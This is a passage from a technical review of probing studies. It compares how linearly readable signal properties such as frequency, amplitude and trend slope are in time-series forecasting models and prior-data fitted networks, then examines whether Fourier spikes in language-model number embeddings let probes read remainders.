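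The highest mean R² over all 34 targets was 0.689, again for MantisV2, a small model trained for classification-style representations and not for forecasting. Among forecasters, Toto reached 0.552, TimesFM 0.381 and Chronos-2 0.365. Detecting components well did not guarantee a high R². The image model TiViT had one of the highest AUROCs, 0.975, but a mean R² of only 0.174.

The paper contrasts the best score with 0.999 for an "oracle", a probe whose input already contains the correct answers. The oracle score confirms that the fitting procedure works, but a model could not reach it from a noisy mixture. A more realistic comparison is a probe on simple statistics of successive windows of the series. Its mean R² was between 0.274 and 0.525, depending on the length of the series, similar to the forecasters' scores.

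The average over 34 targets also hides large differences between properties. These are the R² scores for the three periodic components in mixtures of three, with the median over the 37 systems first and the best system in brackets:

| Property | Sine wave | Sawtooth wave | Square wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.907 (0.968) | 0.825 (0.947) | 0.894 (0.966) |
| Amplitude | 0.349 (0.938) | 0.344 (0.930) | 0.333 (0.959) |
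| Phase | 0.023 (0.291) | 0.072 (0.517) | 0.115 (0.542) |
| Offset | −0.003 (0.087) | −0.002 (0.090) | −0.003 (0.049) |

The frequency of a sine wave has the highest median score of all 34 targets, although the abstract lists frequency among the variables that hidden states may fail to expose. The median for the slope of a linear trend is only 0.629, so the order is the opposite of the one that Pandey and colleagues report. The scores are somewhat optimistic because the best layer for each system and target was chosen on the same data used to compute the score. With validation sets this large, choosing the layer this way is unlikely to explain a median above 0.9.

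Amplitude scores vary most between systems. The middle half of the systems scored between 0.290 and 0.785 for sine waves, and the best reached 0.938. One would expect this spread if some systems normalise their input and others preserve its scale, as Wiliński and colleagues suggested for MOMENT, but *Aionoscope* does not test that explanation.

Probes recover almost no phase information from the typical system, but their target was the raw angle between 0 and 2π, on which a purely circular representation can score at most 0.61. The best score for sine waves, 0.291, is about half of that limit. Pooling can average the phase away, which could explain much of the remaining gap. The results therefore leave open whether these systems represent phase. Probing the unpooled hidden states for cos φ and sin φ would be a fairer test.

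The fitting procedure is another reason for caution about low scores. A probe on the spectrum of the input, which should at least contain the frequencies, had a mean R² of −220 for the longest series. With thousands of training examples per target, a well-fitted linear regression should not do much worse than guessing the mean, so the optimisation probably failed. All 34 targets shared one loss in their original units, although frequency could range over more than 200 Hz and the offset of a wave only from −0.2 to 0.2. The oracle's score rules out a general failure, but some low scores for targets with a small range may come from the fit rather than the hidden states.

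### Nine forecasters against a statistical reference

None of these experiments measured how much of a property could be recovered from the noisy input itself. Yang and colleagues account for this with a ratio that compares each probe with a better-informed statistical reference. The reference computes the posterior mean, which is the average of all possible parameter values weighted by their probability given the observed history. For sine waves, it evaluates 2,048 candidate frequencies and 256 candidate phases.

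The trend slope shows how the ratio works, because its reference has a simple formula. Let σ_S be the standard deviation of the true slopes and σ_e the standard error of the estimated slope. The correlation between the posterior mean and the true slope is then

r* = σ_S / √(σ_S² + σ_e²).

In one dataset, the slopes have a standard deviation of 0.02 and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Over 256 steps, the standard error of the slope estimate is 10 / 1,182 ≈ 0.0085, so the reference has a correlation of 0.92 with the true slopes. If a probe also reaches 0.92, the ratio of its correlation to the reference's is 1.00.

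The design differs from the earlier studies in other ways. Instead of pooling, Yang and colleagues join the hidden states of three to six positions near the end of the series into one long vector. They fit each probe on about 131,000 series and test it on about 33,000 others, which makes the sampling errors very small. In the original set of experiments, the largest standard error was 0.0034. The main comparison gives these ratios:

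| Model | Weights | Frequency | Seasonal dependence | Trend slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 120 million | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 231 million | 0.77 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| TimesFM 3 | 331 million | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| Sundial | 128 million | 0.72 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Toto | 151 million | 0.69 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Time-MoE | 453 million | 0.68 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Timer-XL | 84 million | 0.62 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
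| Moirai | 14 million | 0.59 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| TTM-R2 | 0.8 million | 0.49 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

The median ratio across the seven single-parameter laws in this comparison is 0.98. Sixteen of the 63 ratios are below 0.90, and fifteen of those are for frequency or seasonal dependence. Still, a property isn't always hard to read when the signal is periodic. When the target is how fast a damped sine wave dies out, the ratios are between 0.93 and 1.00.

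The ratios for frequency look better than the corresponding R² values would. The reference has a correlation of 0.99, so a ratio of 0.80 means a correlation of about 0.79. Squaring that gives 0.62, the largest share of the variance in frequency that the probe's predictions could explain after rescaling. For TTM-R2, this maximum is about 0.23. Both are well below the median R² of 0.907 in *Aionoscope*, even though the signals there were mixtures.

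Yang and colleagues used a demanding set of sine waves. In their original dataset, the noise has about seven times the variance of the wave, and the period ranges from 2.5 to 4,096 steps, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. In a window of 256 steps, about 37% of the series complete less than one cycle, half complete fewer than 2.5, and the fastest complete more than 100.

The dataset for the main comparison has fewer series with an incomplete cycle, and the frequency ratio rose by 0.03 to 0.07 for every model, but the order of the models did not change. Dividing by the reference is meant to account for the difficulty of the data, but the reference changed by at most 0.002, so it did not correct for this difference between the datasets. A model's ratio can therefore depend on the mix of frequencies in the dataset.

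Seasonal dependence is probably hard to read because the lag is long and varies between series, not because each value depends on past values. The experiment's mean-reversion law has the same form as its seasonal autoregression, except that each value depends on the previous step instead of the step one period earlier. The coefficient ranges from 0.02 to 0.98 in both laws, and the references have the same correlation. The ratios for mean reversion are between 0.90 and 0.97. For Moirai, the ratio falls from 0.96 with a lag of one step to 0.63 with a lag of one period.

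### Depth and nonlinear probes

The predictions of a linear probe on the raw series have almost exactly zero correlation with frequency, as expected mathematically for waves with random phases. Their correlation with seasonal dependence is also near zero, but the probe recovers the trend slope about as well as the reference. Both frequency and seasonal dependence therefore need nonlinear processing before a linear probe can recover them.

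In the original dataset, six of the eight properties that Yang and colleagues probed reach 95% of their highest ratio by the second layer in eight of the nine models. But frequency takes a median of 38% of the network's depth to reach that level, and seasonal dependence takes 25%. In Chronos-2, frequency reaches it only at the tenth of twelve layers. The ratio for frequency peaks past the midpoint of the network in seven models.

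The ratios rise most steeply across layers in Time-MoE. At its first layer, they are 0.04 for frequency and 0.03 for seasonal dependence, and the ratio for seasonal dependence rises by 0.83 in later layers. Once a property has become accessible, it mostly stays that way, as no ratio in any model falls by more than 0.051 after its peak. In *Aionoscope*, an earlier layer scored higher than the last one on continuous properties in 88 of 111 runs, with a median advantage of 0.05 in R².

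A nonlinear probe recovers only a little more than a linear one. Yang and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 64 or 256 units on the same hidden states. The median gain was 0.046 for frequency and 0.029 for seasonal dependence, and the largest gain for any model was 0.115. The median ratio for frequency was still only 0.71 with the nonlinear probe. Nonlinear encoding, at least of a kind that a small network can learn, therefore explains little of the shortfall. The missing information might be at positions that the probe did not receive, or the forecasting model might have lost it before the selected layer.

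A low score at one location can be misleading, as TimesFM 3 shows. Its ratio for the trend slope is 0.997 when the slopes have a standard deviation of 0.02, but 0.37 when the standard deviation is 0.26. The steeper trends should be easier to measure, and the reference's correlation does rise from 0.92 to 0.999. The score stays low across all twenty layers, and the nonlinear probe does no better. Yet of all nine models, TimesFM 3's forecasts respond most accurately to changes in slope. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a separate detrending pathway, which would let the forecast use the slope even if the probed hidden states didn't carry it.

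## Why is frequency easy to read in some studies and hard in others?

In Yang and colleagues' main comparison, linear probes for the frequency of a sine wave reach 80% of the reference correlation on the best forecaster and 49% on the weakest. Sharma and colleagues fit the same kind of probe to seven prior-data fitted networks and recover frequency with an R² between 0.95 and 1.00. The two groups studied different networks and generated very different waves, and most of the evidence suggests that the difference in waves explains the difference in results.

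### Near-perfect scores in prior-data fitted networks

Sharma and colleagues sampled each wave, sin(2πft + φ), at 250 points over two seconds. They drew the frequency uniformly from 0.5 to 5 Hz, so each window contained one to ten cycles. They chose the phase at random, kept the amplitude constant, and added no noise. The network received the 250 time-value pairs as context and predicted values at other times. They then averaged the last block's hidden states over the positions where the network made predictions.

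Before fitting any probe, they ran a test that has no trained parameters. For every pair among 500 waves, they computed the difference in frequency and the distance between the two pooled hidden states, and then correlated the two sets of numbers. A high correlation means that waves with similar frequencies have similar hidden states. The linear probes came next, with 2,000 waves for each network (1,000 for VA-PFN) and 20% of them held out. A further probe targeted the mixing weight *a* in a sum of two waves,

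y = a sin(2πf₁t + φ₁) + (1 − a) sin(2πf₂t + φ₂).

| Network | Training data | Distance test (correlation) | Frequency (R²) | Mixing weight (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VA-PFN | random functions with known spectra | 0.62 | 0.967 | 0.934 |
| DVA-PFN | random functions with known spectra | 0.85 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| TabPFN 2.5 | synthetic tables | 0.77 | 0.993 | 0.982 |
| TabPFN 3.0 | synthetic tables | 0.79 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
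| TabICLv2 | synthetic tables | 0.94 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| TabSwift | synthetic tables | 0.86 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

Nonlinear probes differed from linear ones by at most 0.027 in R², and the nonlinear probe was slightly worse for VA-PFN. These networks therefore encode frequency almost linearly.

The seventh network, a small version of TabPFN called nanoTabPFN, learned only from decision trees, whose outputs are flat steps with sharp jumps, so its training data contained no waves. Linear probes still recovered the frequency of sine waves with an average R² of 0.951 over five training runs, and a larger version reached 0.989. Sharma and colleagues suggest that any network which predicts from examples has to infer how quickly the target changes with the input, because this determines how far away an example can be and still be informative. For a sine wave, the frequency sets that rate of change.

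The experiment suits a frequency probe because only frequency and phase differ between the waves, and averaging over positions may remove much of the phase. These conditions don't guarantee a high score, since probes on untrained copies of the networks did poorly, but scores fall when the signals become more complicated. For DVA-PFN, a linear probe reaches 0.96 for two frequencies at once and only 0.50 for two frequencies and two amplitudes. Part of that drop may come from the preprocessing, which standardises each signal, removing the overall scale of the amplitudes. This step preserves the mixing weight, which depends only on the ratio between the two waves.

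Sharma and colleagues also ran the distance test on random functions whose rate of variation spanned a 200-fold range. For functions of one variable, the correlation in TabPFN 2.5 was between 0.33 and 0.48, compared with 0.77 for sine waves. They have no explanation for the weaker correlations. The wider range of frequencies could be responsible, but so could the change in the shape of the signals.

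### The same forecasters on easier waves

Forecasting models can also score near the maximum. Besides the plain sine wave, Yang and colleagues tested three kinds of series with several unknown parameters, and each includes at least one frequency. In the "forced diffusion" series, a periodic heat source warms the surface of a material and a sensor records the temperature at some depth:

x_t = b + A Σ (e^(−ζ√k) / k) sin(k(ωt + φ) − ζ√k) + ε_t, for k = 1, 3, 5.

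The constant ζ grows with depth, so the material damps and delays the higher harmonics most. For the drive frequency ω, the probe's correlation is 0.98 to 1.00 times the reference's in the same nine forecasters that score much lower on plain sine waves.

The forecasters can make the frequency of a simple wave linearly accessible without the extra harmonics. Yang and colleagues ran a control with a single tone, matched to their experiment on sums of two tones, and its ratios are between 0.983 and 1.000. Squaring them gives 0.97 to 1.00, almost exactly the range that Sharma and colleagues report for their first six networks. The extra harmonics could still make the frequency a little easier to recover, since the third has between 10% and 31% of the amplitude of the first over the sampled range.

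Adding the second tone lowered the ratio for the first tone's frequency by between 0.005 and 0.126, with the largest loss in Moirai. The two tones came from separate frequency bands, so the labels had an unambiguous order.

Irregular cycles are readable too. In the "linear state space" series, each value depends on the previous two and a random shock, which makes the phase and height of the cycle wander. The ratios for its frequency are between 0.91 and 0.99, higher than for a perfectly regular sine wave in the main comparison. The settings of the generators suggest why:

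| Experiment | Cycles per window | Noise | Steps | Frequency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, sine waves | 1 to 10, spread evenly | none | 250 | R² of 0.967 to 1.000 in six networks |
| Yang and colleagues, forced diffusion | 2 to 8, spread evenly | signal has 1 to 36 times the variance of the noise | 256 for most models | ratio of 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Yang and colleagues, linear state space | 12 to 32, spread evenly | as above | 256 for most models | ratio of 0.91 to 0.99 |
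| Yang and colleagues, original sine waves | 0.06 to 102, spread evenly on a log scale | noise has 7 times the variance of the signal | 256 for most models | ratio of 0.44 to 0.76 |

Context length cannot explain the gap, because it is the same in all three of Yang and colleagues' experiments. Timer-XL receives 288 steps and TTM-R2 receives 512, but the generators add more noise for these models to keep the difficulty about equal. Length may still matter when signals are short. A probe on TabPFN 2.5 scored 0.889 with 120 context points and 0.993 with 250, although Sharma and colleagues caution against comparing scores across the two settings.

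### Noise and the range of frequencies

The easy and hard waves differ most in noise and range, and Yang and colleagues changed both at once. The signal's variance is six times that of the noise in a typical forced-diffusion series but only one seventh of it in the sine-wave dataset, where the signal-to-noise ratio is therefore about 43 times lower.

This noise does not make the frequency unrecoverable. Let η be the ratio of the wave's variance to the noise variance and *N* the number of steps. The Cramér–Rao bound, a standard limit on the precision of unbiased estimators, gives the smallest possible standard deviation for the estimated number of cycles when amplitude and phase are also unknown:

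SD = (N / 2π) · √(12 / (ηN(N² − 1))).

With η = 0.14 and *N* = 256, it is 0.09 cycles. A good estimator could therefore measure the frequency of any wave with a few complete cycles very accurately, even when the phase is unknown.

Noise hurts simple methods much more. For example, the average product of two values 16 steps apart gives a linear probe an R² of 0.98 on clean waves with two to eight cycles. The score stays at 0.98 when the wave has six times the variance of the noise, but falls to about 0.53 when the noise has seven times the variance of the wave. A network that computes something like this average would look almost perfect in the easy experiments and mediocre in the hard one. Dividing by the reference wouldn't correct for that, because the reference uses the noisy data optimally. This could explain why the studies differ, but no one has tested it by varying the noise alone.

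The range of frequencies changes what the correlation measures. Only 19% of the original sine waves have between two and eight cycles. The 16% with periods shorter than eight steps account for 79% of the variance in frequency, so the correlation depends mostly on how well the probe predicts the frequencies of the fastest waves.

Every model's ratio rose slightly on Yang and colleagues' dataset with fewer incomplete cycles, which is some direct evidence that range matters. Incomplete cycles therefore explain a small part of the gap. The rest could come from the fastest waves, noise or both, and a single score for the entire range cannot separate these.

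### When every patch looks the same

Patches may also help explain the difference, because a forecaster that uses them has to combine the shape of the wave inside a patch with how far the phase advances from the start of one patch to the start of the next.

Take a signal sampled 512 times a second and a model with patches of 16 steps, so that 32 patches cover one second. A 32 Hz wave has a period of exactly 16 steps:

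x_{n+16} = sin(2π · 32(n + 16)/512 + φ) = sin(2π · 32n/512 + φ + 2π) = x_n.

At 32 Hz, all 32 patches are identical because each contains exactly one cycle. The model can still detect that cycle, but the phase doesn't change between patches. At 33 Hz, the phase advances by 11.25° per patch, and at 31 Hz it falls back by the same amount. These three waves look nearly alike within a single patch, so the slow phase drift across patches is the best clue for telling them apart.

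Because of aliasing, the drift alone determines the frequency only up to a multiple of 32 Hz. A 65 Hz wave, for example, completes 2.03 cycles per patch, so its phase advances by 11.25°, just like that of the 33 Hz wave. Identifying the right multiple requires the shape of the wave inside the patch.

*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* tests for this effect in the smallest version of Chronos-Bolt, a variant of Chronos with 16-step patches. Pagani and colleagues generated noise-free sine waves from 2 to 250 Hz and trained linear probes on seven binary tasks, each of which is to classify a frequency as being in the lower or upper part of a band. The widest band covers the full range, and the others are successively smaller parts of it.

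They scored the probes by description length instead of plain accuracy. The probe receives its examples in batches and predicts the labels of each batch before training on it. Each label costs −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability that the probe gave to the correct answer. If *L* is the total cost and *L*₀ the cost of guessing at random, the score is

S = 1 − L / L₀.

A score near 1 means the probe learned the task quickly and became confident in the right answers. The score was zero or negative on random labels, so the probes were not simply memorising.

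After each of the four decoder blocks, the scores were close to 1 and accuracy was nearly perfect. After the output layer, mean accuracy fell to 0.957. Accuracy there rose steadily with the task's frequency threshold, from 0.861 at the lowest threshold to 0.995 at the highest.

A drop at the output makes sense if that layer mainly holds the forecast. A perfect forecast of a sine wave with random phase is another sine wave with random phase, and a linear classifier trained on such forecasts would identify frequency only at chance. The probe did much better than chance, possibly because Chronos-Bolt outputs several quantiles for each future step and the spread between them may vary with frequency. Pagani and colleagues do not test this explanation.

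Pagani and colleagues also computed accuracy for individual frequencies. In most tasks, accuracy dropped near the boundary between the two classes, where the waves differ least, and there were isolated failures at 32, 112, 160 and 224 Hz. Three of these are multiples of 32 Hz, at which a whole number of cycles fills each patch. At 112 Hz, 3.5 cycles fill a patch, so the phase shifts by 180° from one patch to the next and the sequence alternates between a patch and its upside-down copy. But 96 Hz is also a multiple of 32 Hz and caused no failure. They conclude that patches are a primary cause but that other parts of the network, such as the encoding of position, probably modify the effect.

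The sampling procedure offers a competing explanation. The number of different windows they could cut from a wave at frequency *f* was at most

512 / gcd(f, 512) − 1,

where gcd is the greatest common divisor. This allows 511 windows for any odd frequency (subject to a general cap), but only 15 at 32, 160 and 224 Hz, and 31 at 112 Hz. The frequencies that failed are therefore also frequencies with very few training and test examples, and one or two errors would change their accuracy considerably. Repeating the probe with another patch length, or with equal numbers of windows, would separate the two explanations.

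Even if patches cause these failures, they explain little of the gap between the studies. Timer-XL uses patches of 96 steps, so a wave with three or six cycles in its 288-step window repeats exactly from one patch to the next. Both frequencies are in the range of the forced-diffusion experiment, where Timer-XL still scores at least 0.98. Patch length also doesn't predict the scores on the hard sine waves. Time-MoE has one hidden state per time step and a ratio of 0.68, while Chronos-2 and Moirai both use 16-step patches and have ratios of 0.80 and 0.59.

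### Pooling, target and score

Pooling does not explain this conflict, although it could matter. Sharma and colleagues average over all positions and get the higher scores. Averaging harms frequency readout less than phase readout because every part of a steady sine wave has the same frequency. Yang and colleagues do not pool, and they get low scores for plain sine waves and high scores for drive frequency with the same readout.

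For mixtures, the pooling method affects probe results. Sharma and colleagues compared a simple average of positions with a learned weighting, using nonlinear probes on DVA-PFN. The learned weighting made no difference for one parameter, but it raised R² from 0.56 to 0.61 for four parameters and from 0.33 to 0.40 for six.

The choice of target could be a much better explanation. Suppose a forecaster stored the logarithm of frequency perfectly along one direction. Over a range of two to eight cycles, the logarithm correlates with frequency at 0.985, so a linear probe would predict frequency very well. Over the range of Yang and colleagues' original sine waves, the correlation is only 0.77. Dividing 0.77 by the reference's correlation gives a ratio of 0.78, slightly above the 0.76 that Chronos-2, the best model, achieves on that dataset.

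A nonlinear encoding of frequency, such as a logarithmic one, may contribute to the low scores, but most of the shortfall has another cause. If the logarithm were the only obstacle, a nonlinear probe could undo it and score close to 1, but Yang and colleagues' nonlinear probes improved the ratio for frequency by at most 0.078 in any model. None of the studies compared probes for frequency, its logarithm and the period on the same hidden states.

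The disagreement is larger than it looks, because the studies use different metrics and Yang and colleagues' ratios would be lower if converted to R². Pandey and colleagues rank spectral properties as the hardest to read, but they base this on raw errors in different units, so their ranking may not conflict with the high scores.

### Architecture and training data

The nine forecasters differ much more on hard waves than on easy ones. Their ratios span less than 0.02 for the single tone but 0.31 for the plain sine wave in the main comparison. Moirai and TTM-R2 score lowest on both. They are the two smallest models and also differ from the others in architecture and training data, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these three factors.

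Sharma and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of architecture. They compare VA-PFN and DVA-PFN, which have the same number of blocks and the same kind of training data. VA-PFN computes its attention weights, which determine how much each context point contributes, from times and values together, while DVA-PFN uses times alone. The R² for frequency is 0.967 for VA-PFN and 0.998 for DVA-PFN. Attention design therefore seems to have a small effect on how well frequency can be read from clean waves, though the probe for VA-PFN also had half as many examples.

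The decision-tree experiment shows that a network can make frequency readable without training on waves. All the test waves were clean, so training data may still matter under noise. Prior-data fitted networks also receive the exact time of every observation as an input, whereas most of the forecasters receive patches. That could be an advantage on difficult signals, but no study has tested both kinds of network on the same waves. No study has varied noise, frequency range, patch length, pooling, target, architecture and training data within one design either, so it is unknown whether a prior-data fitted network would keep its near-perfect score on the waves that the forecasters find hard.

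## Does a periodic pattern in number embeddings make remainders readable?

A language model's number embeddings can have a strong periodic pattern even if a linear probe cannot read remainders from them. Fu and colleagues trained several networks on the same text, and every network's number embeddings had peaks at the same periods. Linear probes predicted a number's last digit with 87% accuracy from a transformer's embeddings but only 12% from those of an LSTM (an older kind of recurrent network), compared with 10% for guessing.

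### The spectrum of number embeddings

A Fourier transform decomposes a sequence into waves. The sequence here consists of the values that one coordinate of the embedding takes for 0, 1, 2 and so on up to *N* − 1. With e(n) as the embedding of the number *n*, the transform at frequency ν (in cycles per number) is

F_ν = (1/√N) Σ e(n) exp(−2πiνn).

F_ν has one entry per coordinate, and the power ‖F_ν‖² is the sum of the entries' squared magnitudes. A Fourier spike at period *T* is a peak in power at ν = 1/T compared with neighbouring frequencies.

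A coordinate that is +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones has all its power at a frequency of 1/2, so it produces a spike at period 2. A coordinate that is any function of the last digit repeats every ten numbers, so it can have power at frequencies of 1/10, 2/10, 3/10, 4/10 and 5/10, which correspond to periods of 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. Spikes at periods 2 and 5 can therefore come from a single pattern in the last digit, without separate features for parity and the remainder modulo 5.

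In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found such spikes in GPT-2-XL, a language model with about 1.5 billion weights and a separate token for every number up to 520. After they fine-tuned it on addition, its number embeddings had spikes at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, four of the five harmonics of ten. Other pretrained models had similar spectra.

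The spikes did not appear when Zhou and colleagues trained the same architecture on addition alone, starting from random weights. This model reached 94.4% accuracy on new sums, compared with 99.7% for the pretrained one. They also trained the smaller GPT-2, which reached 54% when all its weights started out random and 100% in each of five runs when it used frozen embeddings from the pretrained model and only the other weights started out random. The pretrained embeddings therefore contain something that helps a network learn addition, although this experiment does not show that the periodic part is what helps.

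Fu and colleagues, whose team includes all four people who wrote the earlier paper, found the spikes in every pretrained model they examined, from large transformers such as DeepSeek-V3 to recurrent language models and older word embeddings such as GloVe. They also found them without a model, by counting how often each number occurs in a text collection and computing the spectrum of the counts. The counts probably show these spikes because people write round numbers more often than others. A spike in a model's embeddings could therefore reflect only how often each number appears in the training text.

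### Scatter between and within residue classes

A probe can read a remainder if numbers with the same remainder have similar embeddings, compared with the distance between different remainders. Two matrices measure this. Let μ_r be the mean embedding of the numbers with remainder *r*, and μ the mean of all numbers. The between-class scatter describes how far apart the class means are:

S_B = (1/T) Σ_r (μ_r − μ)(μ_r − μ)ᵀ.

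The within-class scatter describes how far individual numbers are from the mean of their own class:

S_W = (1/N) Σ_n (e(n) − μ_r)(e(n) − μ_r)ᵀ, where r is the remainder of n.

For any unit vector *v*, vᵀS_B v is the variance of the class means along *v*, and vᵀS_W v is the variance within the classes along *v*. The trace (Tr) of each matrix is the corresponding total variance over all coordinates.

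The spectrum determines both totals. At a frequency of ℓ/T, with ℓ a whole number, the factor exp(−2πiℓn/T) is the same for all numbers with the same remainder, so the transform depends on the embeddings only through the class means. Let Φ_T be the total power at the frequencies 1/T, 2/T, …, (T−1)/T. Because the Fourier transform preserves sums of squares,

Tr(S_B) = Φ_T / N.

All the other power, except at frequency zero, comes from variation within the classes.

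Fu and colleagues use this identity to prove that if Φ_T is zero, the class means all coincide, and no linear probe can classify remainders modulo *T* above chance. They also prove that a large Φ_T does not ensure that a linear probe will do much better than chance. For any amount of power and any ε > 0, some embeddings have more than that much power at the harmonics of *T*, but no linear classifier applied to them exceeds an accuracy of 1/T + ε.

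The part about zero power holds for a fitted logistic regression but not for every linear classifier. Suppose four even numbers have the values −1, −1, −1 and 3, and four odd numbers all have the value 0. Both classes average to zero, so there is no power at period 2, but a threshold at −0.5 classifies seven of the eight correctly. Logistic regression stays at chance here, as it does whenever the class means coincide.

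### A worked example

To prove the other part, Fu and colleagues construct an embedding with a single coordinate. They write each number as n = r + mT, where *r* is the remainder and *m* counts the complete blocks of *T* numbers below it, and set

e(n) = Ar + Bm.

*A* sets the distance between class means, and *B* spreads out the numbers within each class. With *N* = 8, *T* = 2 and *A* = 1, the even numbers have a mean of 1.5*B* and the odd numbers have a mean of 1.5*B* + 1. These means differ by 1 for any *B*, so the between-class scatter stays at 0.25 and the power at period 2 stays at 8 × 0.25 = 2.

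| B | Embeddings of 0, 2, 4, 6 | Embeddings of 1, 3, 5, 7 | Power at period 2 | Power at the next frequency, 3/8 | Within-class scatter | Best linear accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 | 2 | 0.006 | 0.0125 | 8 of 8 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 0.59 | 1.25 | 5 of 8 |
| 2 | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 2 | 2.34 | 5 | 5 of 8 |

At *B* = 0.1, any threshold between 0.3 and 1 separates even from odd numbers. At *B* = 1, the two classes overlap and some even numbers have the same embedding as odd ones, so no threshold classifies more than five numbers correctly, even though the spike at period 2 is still there. Strict interleaving, where the classes alternate without ties, requires *B* to be larger than (T − 1)A, which is 1 here.

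At *B* = 2, the embedding is the number itself. The power at period 2 is still 2, but this is the lowest value in the spectrum apart from frequency zero, so there is no spike. The theorem is about power, but this case alone would not show that a visible spike can be misleading.

If *B* stays at 0.1 and *N* rises from 8 to 1,000, the even numbers spread from 0 to 49.9 and the odd ones from 1 to 50.9. The power at period 2 is then about 400 times that of its neighbours, yet the best threshold correctly classifies only 51% of the numbers as even or odd.

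The general proof counts intervals. A linear classifier with *T* classes divides a line into at most *T* intervals and gives each a single label. If the classes are strictly interleaved, each run of *T* consecutive points contains every class once, so the label is right for one point in *T*. The boundaries can add at most T − 1 correct answers, so

accuracy ≤ 1/T + (T − 1)/N.

For eight numbers and two classes, the limit is 5/8. For 1,000 numbers and ten classes, it is 10.9%.

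The counterexample works only because both terms lie on the same line. In a plain-language summary of the paper, Fu and colleagues describe *A* and *B* as vectors on independent axes. A probe could then read the remainder along one axis and ignore the other. The proof in the paper uses single numbers, so it does not have this problem.

### The direction of the scatter

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so it matters whether the class means differ in a direction in which the numbers within each class vary little. Fisher's ratio, a multi-class form of the criterion that Wiliński and colleagues maximised, measures this for the best direction:

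λ = max over v of (vᵀS_B v) / (vᵀS_W v).

With a single coordinate, it is the between-class scatter divided by the within-class scatter. This ratio is 20, 0.2 and 0.05 for the three rows of the worked example.

Suppose embeddings have two dimensions, with a within-class variance of 100 along the first and 0.01 along the second, and the class means have a variance of 1. If the class means differ along the first dimension, the ratio of between-class to within-class variance is 0.01, and the classes overlap almost completely. If they differ along the second, the ratio is 100. The embeddings in these two cases can have exactly the same power spectrum, because the spectrum adds up the power of all dimensions.

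Fu and colleagues derive limits on what the power can reveal about the ratio. With λ_max(S_W) and λ_min(S_W) as the largest and smallest within-class variances in any direction,

Φ_T / (N(T − 1) λ_max(S_W)) ≤ λ ≤ Φ_T / (N λ_min(S_W)).

The upper bound is (T − 1) · λ_max(S_W)/λ_min(S_W) times the lower bound. The ratio λ_max(S_W)/λ_min(S_W) is the condition number of S_W, which is large when the variation within classes is much larger in some directions than in others.

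### Four representations of the same numbers

For their main comparison, Fu and colleagues trained networks of about 300 million weights on roughly 10 billion tokens of educational web text. They tested a transformer, an LSTM and Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent network with a linear memory. They then fitted a logistic regression probe to predict remainders from the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999, using cross-validation with 900 numbers for training and the other 100 for testing. They also gave the probe the raw frequency of each number in the training text.

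Fu and colleagues report these results, with kappa in per cent, so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect:

| Representation | Kappa, T = 2 | Kappa, T = 5 | Kappa, T = 10 | Power Φ₁₀ | Fisher's ratio, T = 10 | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 64 | 85 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 122 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 95 | 55 | 78 | 24.6 | 20.0 | 126 |
| LSTM | 9 | 3 | 2 | 337.4 | 0.29 | 8,569 |
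| Number frequencies | 4 | 4 | 3 | 94.0 | 0.046 | not applicable |

The LSTM has ten times the transformer's power at the harmonics of 10, but its Fisher's ratio is about 80 times smaller. Power is a poor basis for comparing networks because doubling the length of every embedding would quadruple it without changing what a probe can read, whereas Fisher's ratio does not depend on length. The spectra look alike after Fu and colleagues divide each by its median, so a difference in scale does not explain the LSTM's spikes.

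The LSTM's spectrum closely resembles that of the raw number frequencies. Fu and colleagues suggest that its embeddings contain little about numbers beyond how common they are. This would explain why the spectrum has spikes even though remainders cannot be read from the embeddings. Numbers with the same last digit, such as 137 and 147, may be about equally common, but many numbers with other last digits may be just as common, so frequency alone would not identify the last digit.

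The theorem does not fully explain the LSTM's failure. Its counterexample lies on a line, whereas these networks embed only 1,000 numbers in 1,024 dimensions, where some linear classifier can usually fit any labelling of the numbers perfectly. The near-zero kappa means that what the probe learned from 900 numbers did not generalize to the other 100. Because there are more dimensions than numbers, Fisher's ratio is also defined only after projecting the embeddings to at most 990 dimensions, and its value may depend on that projection.

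The transformer's kappa is lower for the remainder modulo 5 than for the remainder modulo 10, even though the last digit determines both. Its kappa of 85 for the ten classes modulo 10 corresponds to an accuracy of 87%. Converting those predictions into remainders modulo 5 would give an accuracy of at least 87%, compared with 71% for the probe trained directly on remainders modulo 5. This gap would be expected if the embeddings partly arrange last digits on a ten-point circle, where digits with the same remainder modulo 5, such as 2 and 7, are on opposite sides.

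The transformer also has a kappa of 35 for the remainder modulo 4, which Fu and colleagues describe as nontrivial. But a probe that could detect only parity, with the accuracy observed here, and guessed between the two remaining classes would have a kappa of 32. So there is little evidence that this model represents anything about division by 4 except whether a number is even.

### Changes to the training text

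To find out what makes remainders readable, Fu and colleagues retrained the transformer on altered versions of the text or with restrictions on what it could see. All versions produced nearly identical Fourier spectra, but the probe scores varied widely:

| Condition | Kappa, T = 10 |
|---|---|
| Original text, 1,024 tokens of context | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| 64 tokens of context | 72.0 |
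| At most two numbers visible together | 53.0 |
| 8 tokens of context | 51.7 |
| 4 tokens of context | 47.4 |
| One number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| 2 tokens of context | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between documents | 28.8 |
| Numbers resampled at random | chance |

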